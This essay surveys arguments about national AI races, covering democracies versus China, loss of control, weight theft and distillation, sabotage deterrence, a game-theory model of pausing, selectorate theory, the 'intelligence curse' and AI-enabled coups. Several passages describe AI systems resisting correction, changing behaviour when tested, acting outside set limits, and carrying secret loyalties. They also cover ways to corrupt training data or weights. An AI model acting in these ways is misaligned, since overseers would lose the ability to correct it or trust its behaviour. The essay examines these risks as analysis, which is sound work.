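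The magazine argues that by that standard the United States is more dangerous than China. It cites the Vietnam War, the overthrow of foreign governments, the wars that followed the September 11 attacks, the recent seizure of Venezuela's president, and threats to take Greenland. It finds nothing comparable in China's record. It concludes that Washington should work with Beijing through international institutions, and warns that two armed alliances could turn a small incident into a world war, as in 1914.

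The magazine is right that foreigners need to know how a state treats foreigners. But its question is too narrow if everybody's interests count. AI that made the Chinese government's rule permanent would be a disaster for the 1.4 billion people who live under it, even if China never attacked anyone. Repression also crosses borders. In 2023, for example, the Hong Kong police offered rewards of HK$1 million for information leading to the arrest of activists living overseas.

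Comparing the two countries' records is also less informative than it looks, because the United States has had far more power to intervene abroad and so more chances to misuse it. China has fought its neighbours, including Vietnam in 1979, and it rejected a 2016 tribunal ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. Nobody knows how China would behave with a decisive strategic advantage. America's conduct in the decades when it had no equal is some guide to how it might use such an advantage, and that conduct isn't wholly reassuring.

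Research on the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely if ever fight one another, bears on the dispute. Michael Doyle argued in 1983 that liberal states with secure constitutions had never gone to war with each other. Critics question what explains this. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa found in 1995 that the evidence for the pattern was clear only after 1945, when the Cold War gave most democracies a common enemy. Doyle also stressed that liberal states often fight non-liberal states, and sometimes treat them with more suspicion than they deserve.

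If the finding holds, it supports part of Amodei's plan, because a coalition of democracies would probably not use AI weapons against its own members. It is much less reassuring for people in countries outside the coalition, because democracies do fight governments like theirs.

One explanation for the peace between democracies, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, is that citizens are slow to consent to a war they will have to fight and pay for. AI could weaken this restraint, because a government with a cheap army of machines could attack another country without risking many of its voters' lives. Concern for those lives can also make a democracy more brutal. Alexander Downes found in 2006 that democracies were no less likely than other states to target enemy civilians in long wars of attrition, where leaders become desperate to win and to limit their own side's losses.

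Courts and a free press do sometimes protect foreigners. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention in American courts. Journalists exposed the abuse of Iraqi prisoners at Abu Ghraib, and military courts convicted some of the soldiers responsible.

American surveillance law shows how far this protection can fall short. Since 2008 Congress has allowed intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, while forbidding them to target Americans in the same way. In 2022 President Biden gave people in approved countries, chiefly in Europe, a new body to hear their complaints, after the European Union's highest court had struck down the arrangement that let companies send Europeans' data to the United States. Europeans got more protection because their own institutions could harm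 American business, which people in poorer countries generally can't do.

Voters can also be generous to foreigners. The US government estimates that its programme against HIV, which began in 2003, has saved about 25 million lives, mostly in Africa. But in 2025 a new president cut foreign aid deeply, and the people who depended on it had no say. Democracy gives foreigners some protection through courts, journalists and the conscience of voters, but no reliable way to remove a government that harms them.

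### How "democracies" becomes "America"

People can sincerely raise a concern that later helps justify a different aim. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American officials worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI. Their concern then narrowed to China as an "authoritarian" state, and their policy came to combine slowing China with helping American companies reach AGI.

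A speaker can move from "democracies should lead" to "America should lead" without noticing the change. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote in 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Taken literally, that rules out Britain and Japan as well as China, and someone who cared only about democracy would have no reason to exclude Britain or Japan.

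Appeals to national values can also make regulation itself seem foreign. At Senate subcommittee hearings in 2023 and 2024, Rijul Gupta, who ran DeepMedia AI, warned against "adopting the Chinese model approach" and against China's regulations. If regulation seems Chinese, a company that wants none can present its wish as patriotism. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) uses the term AI nationalism for claims that AI embodies a nation's values, and finds that Altman linked American values to unfettered development by talking about small businesses. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the same pressure against regulation in both parties, citing a May 2025 Senate hearing at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both wanted to beat China.

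Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has taken this reasoning furthest. When he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. He would accept weapons that might not do what Americans want in order to get them sooner.

Officials can pursue national advantage openly, without using democratic language as a cover. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" and promises economic and military benefits to whoever has the largest AI industry. When officials do appeal to democratic values, critics can quote them if the government breaks its own standards.

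The effect is clearest in policies on spending, exports and regulation. None of these statements instructs a company to train an AI to put Americans' interests above other people's. They make such an instruction easier to defend, which is less than the critics allege.

The language has also lost credibility in China. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 Shanghai conference said the Action Plan's first line had made life very hard for people in China who want safety rules. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 and the Speaker of the House rejected one, the state-run Global Times published Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), in which Chinese experts describe both men as trying to contain China. State media have an interest in that reading, but it has some basis, because Amodei does want to preserve the American lead.

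### A test for telling principle from cover

Someone who wants democracies to lead because of their values should accept limits on what their own country does with the system, since some uses would violate those values whichever country was responsible. The limits should protect foreigners as well as citizens. The person should also be nearly as happy for another democracy to lead. Someone who only wants national advantage has no reason to agree to any of this except to look good, so it matters whether anyone could enforce the limits.

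Amodei passes much of this test. He wants democracies to limit their own use of AI, share chips with one another and eventually open their coalition to everyone, and he would let the government block his own company's models. His position is weakest in protecting foreigners. His firmest prohibitions, on mass surveillance and propaganda, apply at home. He wants courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons, but they would be those of the countries that own the weapons, and the people at risk would mostly live elsewhere. Current Affairs notes that his 19,000-word January essay never mentions the United Nations.

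Democratic values look more like a cover for national advantage in OpenAI's 2025 advice on the AI Action Plan than in Amodei's proposals. The advice describes a contest between "American-led AI built on democratic principles" and the autocratic AI of the Chinese Communist Party, and it mentions China more than 30 times. The proposals that Transformer describes would speed up data centres, put more AI into government and loosen copyright. None of them would limit what the United States does with AI or protect anyone abroad, and the phrase "American-led" leaves no room for another democracy to lead. Every proposal would still make sense as a way to beat China if the references to democratic principles were deleted, whereas the limits Amodei proposes would lose their justification without his appeal to democratic values.

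OpenAI wrote the document for an administration that wanted American dominance, so it is poor evidence of what the company's staff privately believe. OpenAI later supported a slower pace and independent evaluators, but those positions concern whether its models are safe, and a safe model could still put Americans first.

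## Would the nation that wins a race get a system that serves it?

People who argue about who should build superintelligence first usually assume that the winner will have a working system to direct. That requires the nation to control the system, which would otherwise serve no human at all, and to keep rivals from wrecking the project before it is finished. To gain an advantage over other nations, it must also stop them from stealing or copying what it built. If a spy copies the system, the original may still serve its builder well, but the spy's employer will have one too.

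Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers of a race slightly differently. A rival may overtake the racing state, the race may start a war, or humans may lose control of AI altogether. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new because warheads don't have goals of their own.

### Losing control

Max Tegmark expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it, so he thinks the winner would by default lose power to the system it built. He makes this argument in his October 2024 essay against the entente strategy, *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion*. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls the AGI race a "suicide race" because both sides would lose massively as soon as either finished. He also thinks an American push would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both countries would then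 cut corners on safety.

The argument depends most on his expectation that AGI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He bases this on his research group's work on AI safety since 2017, on how little companies spend on control compared with capabilities, and on their safety work, most of which he says trains a model not to say harmful things and may leave its underlying goals unchanged. He challenges opponents to publish a plan for controlling AGI. His expectation is an informed judgement, but the lack of a published plan in 2024 doesn't prove that nobody will find one.

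Rendall and colleagues explain how control could fail. Many different goals can produce the behaviour that developers reward, so developers can't tell from good training results which goal the system has acquired. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so even one with a harmless-sounding goal could resist correction. A national mandate doesn't prevent this, because training a system to favour Americans could fail in the same way as training it to favour everyone.

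In 2026 developers and outside investigators reported several incidents in which AI agents acted outside the limits set for them. Those agents were not superintelligent, and people found out what they had done. But Rendall and colleagues also point out that leading systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour, so passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

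In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that speed makes the problem worse. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, and Schmidt and Wang had both warned Washington about Chinese competition. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI, each doing research 100 times as fast as a human, designing the next generation. Even if progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Developers couldn't rehearse the later stages at full scale without risking disaster. They conclude that, with existing safeguards, losing control of such a process at full speed would be "highly likely and the default". A slower process or better safeguards could lead to a different result.

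Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the same point to argue against racing. Superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage only if AI improved so quickly that rivals had no time to catch up or intervene. Such rapid progress would also leave the least time to develop methods of control, and a system that could defeat every army would be the worst one to lose control of. Slower progress would make control easier but winning less valuable. The paper takes no position on how likely loss of control is.

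An early commenter on Tegmark's essay replied that the main question is whether loss of control is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule, and guessed that Amodei considers authoritarian rule much more likely. If that view is right, a democracy might reasonably accept the risk of racing, but it could still end up with a system that doesn't serve it.

### Theft and copying

A trained AI consists largely of its weights, the numbers that developers adjust in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the system, remove its safeguards and train it to do something else. A specification that put Americans first would therefore not stop a foreign government with a copy of the weights from using the system for its own purposes.

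Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals can keep pace with a national project if their spies can get in, and have a reason to attack it if they can't. Even the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union. Cutting the project's computers off from outside networks and watching its staff closely would make theft harder, but could also drive away talented researchers. Concentrating the work in one guarded place would make it easier to destroy.

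A company can copy a model's capabilities without a spy by distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies said the companies had sent American models millions of requests since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and had passed them through intermediaries to hide where they came from.

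The accusation comes from a rival government and concerns models whose makers sell access to them. A secret state project could prevent distillation by not letting outsiders query its model, but a bribed employee could still take the weights. A government that wanted to earn money from its system or share it with allies would have to let outsiders use it and accept some copying.

### Sabotage and war

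Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rivals would let a national project finish. They argue that a state that sees a competitor approaching superintelligence is in danger either way, because the competitor could dominate everyone if it keeps control of the AI, and the AI might do so if the competitor loses control. The threatened state would therefore rather disable the project. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which each nuclear power could destroy the other even after being attacked.

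A state could begin by spying on the project to find its weak points. It could then use blackmailed employees or hackers to corrupt the training data or the weights, so that the finished AI performed badly. Training is unpredictable enough that the developers might blame an ordinary fault. If that failed, the state could launch open cyberattacks on the data centres' cooling or power supply, and eventually bomb them. Burying the data centres wouldn't solve the problem, because construction would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it was ready. The three conclude that any project aiming at a monopoly can expect rivals to disable it. They therefore oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which satellites could easily find.

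They describe this deterrence as already in place. Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They note that experts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a project, and that bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. Still, the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively. They worry particularly about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims.

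According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could race without a serious risk of war in only three cases. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no need to race. The project might stay secret, which they think is unlikely because it would use so much energy and so many chips. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be close, and the Americans would have no spare time for safety.

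### When would a pause serve both states?

A race can make everyone worse off and still be rational for each state, because a state may gain by continuing if the others stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a game-theory model to find out when racing is no longer rational. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its writers work at the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded and which campaigns against building superintelligence until it is safe. Leonard Dung co-wrote both this paper and Rendall and colleagues', so the two are not independent.

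The model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses to race or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (the winner takes everything). A catastrophe does damage *C* to both states. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A state's expected payoff is the average of its payoffs from winning and losing, weighted by the probability of each, with the risk of catastrophe included in both.

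Suppose two equally advanced states compete for everything (*W* = 1), and the model's measure of technological uncertainty is 0.1, its lowest setting in the paper's examples. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%. The expected payoffs depend on *C*:

| Choices | Catastrophe as bad as winning is good (*C* = 1) | Catastrophe twice as bad (*C* = 2) |
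|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 each | 0.50 each |
| One races, the other pauses | 0.57 for the racer, 0.06 for the other | 0.45 for the racer, −0.06 for the other |
| Both race | 0.28 each | 0.13 each |

When *C* is 1, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer a mutual pause. When *C* is 2, a state does better by pausing if its rival pauses (0.50 against 0.45), but it should still race if its rival races. This is a trust dilemma, in which both states want to stop but each needs to be confident that the other will. Katzke and Futerman also describe the race this way.

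In general, a state gains from joining a pause when

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − *e*^−(1 − *s*)/*σ*) × (1 − *P*) − 1

Here *s* is the chance that a state that races and wins avoids catastrophe (0.85), *σ* is the technological uncertainty, and *P* is the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. For the two equal states, the threshold is about 1.6. Above about 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. If losing safely were worth 30% of winning (*W* = 0.7), the first threshold would fall to about 0.8, which is one reason bargains to split the gains could matter.

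A threshold of 1.6 seems easy to meet if catastrophe means human extinction, but whether a government meets it depends on how it compares extinction with domination by a rival. In Katzke and Futerman's example, American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they will build. In Roussel and colleagues' model, such officials would have a *C* of zero and would race against an equal rival. Inspections that cut the chance of a secret Chinese project below 10% would reverse the decision in Katzke and Futerman's example.

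The model also favors pausing by assuming that a pause removes all risk and that one of the states eventually wins safely. These assumptions fit a delay until the technology is safe better than a permanent ban. If pausing only halved the 15% risk, and racing gave the same advantage in speed, the threshold for two equal states would rise from 1.6 to about 3.8.

Hendrycks and colleagues think voluntary pauses will fail because armed forces want the capabilities a pause would forbid and nobody could check that the other side had stopped. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI, which should make inspection feasible. Inspection may be feasible only for a while. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

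### Would a long lead make the winner more careful?

Aschenbrenner and Amodei would reply that these dangers are greatest in a close race, and that a country far ahead can slow down without losing its lead. The model partly supports them. If the frontrunner has a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale, it has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. With that lead, it prefers to pause whenever the laggard does, however small *C* is, and once *C* exceeds about 1.4 it would pause even if the laggard raced.

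But the lead makes the laggard less willing to stop, because it has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners. It now joins a pause only if *C* is above about 3.6, up from 1.6. If *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, and the frontrunner's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%. With a lead of 0.5, its chance would still be 97% if it paused alone. The frontrunner can therefore be cautious without greatly reducing its chance of winning only when its lead is much larger than the advantage a rival gains by being reckless. The leads in the model aren't expressed in months.

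A long lead may also invite sabotage, since a state with no hope of winning has less to lose by attacking. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that China would not go to war to stop the project and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. They also see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned.

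Better evidence could help settle the disagreement, especially evidence on how long it takes to make a powerful system controllable. Researchers could test whether methods that control one generation of AI still work on the next without major changes, and record how long it takes to fix the ones that fail. The 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for might be enough if fixes take months, but no plausible lead would be enough if they take decades, as Tegmark thinks possible.

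It also matters whether leads last and whether leaders use them to make their systems safer. If Chinese companies kept matching new American models within a few months, even after the United States closed the loopholes in chip controls and stopped most distillation, the promised buffer would probably never exist. If the gap grew and American developers put much more computing power into safety, or delayed systems they could have released, that would support Aschenbrenner and Amodei. If they used the extra time to build more powerful models sooner, that would support their critics. If sabotage increased as the gap widened, that would count against a long lead even if the leader were careful.

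Some safety work doesn't depend on who is ahead, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of its most dangerous technology. For that reason, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing methods of controlling AI for the same reason.

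## Would it serve the citizens or the government in power?

If a nation builds a superintelligence, keeps it under control and stops rivals from copying it, a small number of officials will probably decide what it does. In the past, officials had to pay some attention to citizens because they couldn't govern without them. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can work slowly, workers can strike and taxpayers can hide their income. In February 1986, Filipino troops refused to attack the crowds protecting rebel officers in Manila, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled the country within days. Amodei's point that AI could free autocrats from this check would apply to any government whose superintelligence ran the army, the ministries and the factories.

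### Why rulers share with their people

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two other political scientists set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that leaders want above all to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. In an American presidential election, the winning coalition is the voters who give a candidate a majority in the Electoral College. In a dictatorship, it may be a few generals and security chiefs.

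Leaders can reward their coalition with private goods, such as cash and contracts, or with public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everyone. Let *R* be the government's revenue, *S* the number of people in the selectorate and *W* the number in the winning coalition. A challenger tempts the leader's supporters by promising to split all the revenue among his own coalition, giving each member *R*/*W*. But he could choose anyone from the selectorate, so a supporter who defects has only a *W*/*S* chance of being included. The offer is worth *R*/*W* × *W*/*S*, or *R*/*S*. The leader can keep the coalition loyal by paying each member slightly more than that, which leaves the leader almost *R*(1 − *W*/*S*).

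Suppose revenue is $100 billion and the selectorate (the people with a say in choosing the leader) is 10 million, so each supporter costs about $10,000. A dictator with 1,000 essential supporters pays them $10 million and keeps the rest. A leader who needs 5 million supporters would have to pay out half the revenue. Building hospitals is usually cheaper than handing out that much cash, because one hospital serves many supporters. People who backed the opposition can use it too.

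Superintelligence could shrink the winning coalition. A dictator whose machines did the work of soldiers, police and civil servants might need only a handful of engineers, and eventually nobody. *W* would then be close to zero, and the leader could keep nearly all the revenue.

The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that members of a small ruling circle often have power of their own, through seniority or skill, and may keep it if the leader falls, so they can bargain harder than the calculation implies. But a general's independence depends largely on the troops who follow him, and he would lose it if machines that obeyed the ruler replaced those troops.

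People outside the coalition matter because they can revolt. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions, and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno De Mesquita and Smith (2010) argue that a leader who faces this threat can buy people off with more public goods or restrict the ones that help rebels organise, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. The choice depends partly on how the government gets its money. Censorship probably does less damage to a government funded by oil or AI than to one that taxes a skilled workforce.

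The theory also predicts that leaders widen their coalition when they mainly fear a revolt and shrink it when they mainly fear a coup (Smith 2022). If AI made revolts hopeless and coups easier, leaders would have more reason to concentrate power.

### When the state's money stops coming from people

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power. A state that lives on taxes builds schools and roads partly because they make its citizens more productive. If AI could do every job more cheaply, the state would lose this financial reason to fund schools and roads, even if parents still wanted human teachers. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

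Drago and Laine's term "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that lives on oil needs little more than the workers, roads and ports to export it. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect. Oil states still need people to run them, and their rulers have a reason to develop other industries because they know the oil will run out. AI could replace the people and wouldn't run out.

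Oil states differ widely, however. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, each was ruled by one autocrat for decades, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman spent heavily on public services, and its child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money, infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010.

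Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI. Such a government could detect nearly every serious threat and use drones to defeat an uprising. A ruler who had bought people off could also go back to repressing them later.

Norway is the most hopeful exception. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its people are among the richest and happiest in the world. But Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while already highly democratic countries did not. Few countries are as well governed as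 Norway, so Drago and Laine doubt that many could follow its example.

Norway is also a weak test of their theory. It has managed its oil money well, but its government has always depended on its citizens. Oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, by their own figure, and much of the rest comes from people who work.

Researchers also disagree about how strong the resource curse is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011, using data going back to 1800, that dependence on oil and minerals did not promote dictatorship in the long run. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments of many oil-producing countries took control of the industry from foreign companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect depends on whether the government controls the income.

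Votes may also protect people better than the comparison with oil states suggests. Retired people pay little tax on earnings, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions, partly because they vote in large numbers. Citizens whose labour nobody needed could likewise vote for a share of the income from AI, as long as elections still decided who governed. That would require officials to count the votes honestly and soldiers to refuse to help the loser stay in office.

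### How a few people could capture the system

Armies rarely attempt coups in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three ways AI could weaken this restraint. Their analysis is a forecast, since it considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, hacking and political strategy.

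The most obvious danger is singular loyalty, where an AI obeys one person or a small group, whatever the law says. A leader could want this to get things done, without planning a coup. A head of state could argue that military robots ought to obey the commander-in-chief, just as today's military AI follows instructions and leaves human operators to check whether those instructions are legal. In one hypothetical case, designers train robot soldiers to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first when they conflict. A government could rush the robots into service during a war scare before anyone fixed the problem.

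An AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. When Forethought published its analysis, developers could already train models to deceive people, but the deception was crude and easy to discover. Secret loyalties could become harder to find if AI takes over the research and fewer people see how each new system is built. If one project is far ahead of the rest, outside auditors might lack adequate tools to examine its work.

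The third danger is that a few people gain exclusive access to the most capable AI. By April 2025, only three companies had ever held the top score on a demanding test of scientific knowledge, and the number of leading companies could shrink as costs rise or if a government merges their projects. Power could also become more concentrated inside each project. Researchers now need access to the best models to do their jobs, but their managers could take that access away once AI did the research.

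A government could misuse its system without staging a coup. Most governments have legal powers that they rarely use because they don't have enough staff. With cheap AI labour, a ruling party could investigate every opponent for every minor offence and leave its friends alone.

*The Intelligence Curse* is less certain that AI would make coups easier. A coup would need fewer people to cooperate, but designers could build limits on what an army may do into its software, whereas human armies rely on custom and training. This would help only if the designers chose good limits and the ruler couldn't remove them.

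### Presidents and chief executives

A president and the head of an AI company would face different obstacles. The interviewer Daniel Filan, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, asked Davidson to compare them, and his answers come to roughly this:

| | Head of state | Head of an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the best AI | Would have to intervene in its development | Has it by default |
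| Loyalty of AI in the army and government | Can demand it openly, citing the powers of the office | Would have to hide it |
| Risk of exposure | Low, because little is secret | Lasting, because a new test could reveal the loyalty years later |
| Other obstacles | Opposition from courts, legislators and officials | Military systems have many different parts, which other people may inspect |

Davidson sees arguments on both sides about which is more likely. He thinks an army of robots that simply obeyed the president would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it, since its writers never considered robots. This legal uncertainty gives a president an advantage that no company's chief executive has.

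Filan suggested that a company able to give an AI a secret loyalty should worry that the AI might also have secret goals of its own. Davidson replied that the company might trust its own tests, which could be much better than those available to outsiders. But he agreed that this worry might make executives slower to deploy their systems across the army.

These dangers remain even if engineers learn to control AI, because a system that reliably does what its operator wants is what someone trying to seize power would need. If the operator wrongly believed the system was under control, the coup might still succeed, and the AI might later replace the new ruler.

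### Would several leaders be safer than one?

If one leader is dangerous, a nation could share control of its system with others. MacAskill and Hadshar's toy calculation puts the risk at 20% with one leader and 0.16% with four who must all agree, assuming the leaders' characters are independent.

A country faces the 20% risk of an authoritarian leader again each time it changes leader. Over five leaders, the chance that at least one is authoritarian is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If four countries each have five leaders and all change them at the same time, the chance that all four ever have authoritarian leaders at once is only about 0.8%.

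However, a depression or a war, like the shared political movement that Dukakis described, could bring similar leaders to power in several countries at once. Suppose there is a chance *c* that one such cause decides the character of every leader, so that either all of them are authoritarian (with a 20% chance) or none are. Otherwise their characters remain independent. For *n* countries, the chance that all the leaders are authoritarian is

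0.2*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.2ⁿ

| Chance of a common cause (*c*) | Four countries | Eight countries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16% | 0.0003% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

Even a 10% chance of a common cause makes the four-country arrangement 13 times as dangerous as the simple model implies, and doubling the number of countries barely helps. Members whose politics change independently would add more protection than a larger number of similar members. MacAskill and Hadshar cite a survey in which 31% of people in the countries most likely to join called rule by a strong leader or the military a good way to govern, compared with 64% across all 24 countries surveyed. They take this as a reason to admit only democracies, but 31% is also enough support for a movement that spreads across borders.

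The voting rules matter just as much. If four members have equal votes and three can decide, the chance that at least three leaders are authoritarian is 2.7%, assuming the risks are independent. If one member instead has 45% of the votes, the other three split the rest equally and a simple majority decides, the chance that authoritarian leaders control a majority is 10.4%. If one member has more than half the votes, the risk is 20% however many partners it has. MacAskill and Hadshar want weighted votes, partly to make the project more acceptable to the United States, and a powerful country might demand a majority as a condition of joining.

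Requiring unanimity would prevent one leader from taking over but give every leader a veto. There is a 59% chance that at least one of four leaders is authoritarian. That leader could block tighter safeguards or refuse to replace a temporary agreement when it expired.

All these figures assume the leaders obey the vote. If the computers are all in one country, its leader might be able to send the foreign staff home and keep the machines. The risk would then return to 20%, unless the partners could disable the system or cut off something it needed.

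### One-party states and democracies

A one-party state typically has a large selectorate, the members of the party, and a small winning coalition. The leader can therefore easily replace supporters, which makes them obedient. Stalin could promote almost anyone, including Nikita Khrushchev, the son of peasants, so his subordinates knew he could replace any of them.

Davidson thinks countries such as China and Russia are at very large risk of an executive coup, in which a head of state removes the remaining checks on his own power. Their rulers have already removed many such checks. China's army officially serves the Communist Party, so nobody would need to hide an AI's loyalty to the party. Chinese citizens have some protection because the leadership needs economic growth and fears unrest, but a superintelligence could provide the growth and suppress the unrest. Party officials would be in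 danger too, since a ruler who no longer needed the citizens could also govern without most of the party, so they have a selfish reason to oppose a system that obeys one person.

A ruling party that expects to lose an election sooner or later has a similar reason to want limits on what a superintelligence may do. If the system takes orders from whoever holds office, the opposition will control it once the government loses. Forethought argues more broadly that even powerful people should support safeguards while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power.

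The argument is weaker for a party that thinks it can use the system to avoid losing. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues found that democratic leaders last about half as long in office as autocrats, so leaders have a personal reason to weaken the institutions that can remove them. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades before its leaders gradually removed the checks on their power. Most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020.

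In September 2026 President Trump rejected calls for guardrails on AI and said the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Axios reported. A capable president might well stop a company or a foreign government from misusing a superintelligence. But if the president were the only guardrail, nothing would protect citizens from a president who misused it, and voters would have to judge every future president's character correctly. This is the case with one leader and a 20% risk in MacAskill and Hadshar's model.

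### Would nationalisation prevent capture?

Many people who want the state to take over the AI companies fear capture by the companies' owners. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) describes the owners as oligarchs with a weapon of mass destruction and calls the matter "a sovereignty question". Ackerman wants the public to take the companies without compensation, unlike France, which paid huge sums for the firms it nationalised in the 1980s. He suggests using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over private industry.

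Ackerman also objects that the AI companies are embedding themselves in what he calls the Security State. Yet the law he wants to use would give power to the president, who commands the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Unless Congress added controls, confiscation could transfer the companies from the oligarchs to the government without giving citizens more say. Congress might have to act anyway, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

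Thierer warns in an article for the R Street Institute that government control of information technology has historically threatened free speech, freedom in general and innovation. His warning applies especially to a government that owns the AI its critics use to write, search and organise. But private ownership alone doesn't prevent capture. If one company were far ahead, competition would no longer restrain it, and the general regulations Thierer favours would have to control a company that might know much more about the technology than its regulators.

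MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a government-led project because democratic governments have long experience of holding political power, whereas company boards were not designed for it and are untested at it. They also admit that governments face fewer checks than companies do, so state control might concentrate power further. The commenter damc4 replied that democratic governments are also untested in situations where a few officials could seize so much power so quickly.

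Hadshar also co-wrote Forethought's analysis of coups, which advises governments not to put all AI development into one project unless they need to do so to reduce other risks. It recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers and that no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Separate companies and a government that regulates them can restrain each other. A single state project would remove that check, so it would need strong oversight from legislators, courts and independent inspectors.

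## Could the system be bound to the law instead of to officeholders?

When machines replace the soldiers and civil servants who might refuse an order, a ruler no longer needs their consent. Some lawyers want to restore this check by building AI that obeys the law first and its operator second. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts should refuse to break the law, even when breaking it would help the people they work for.

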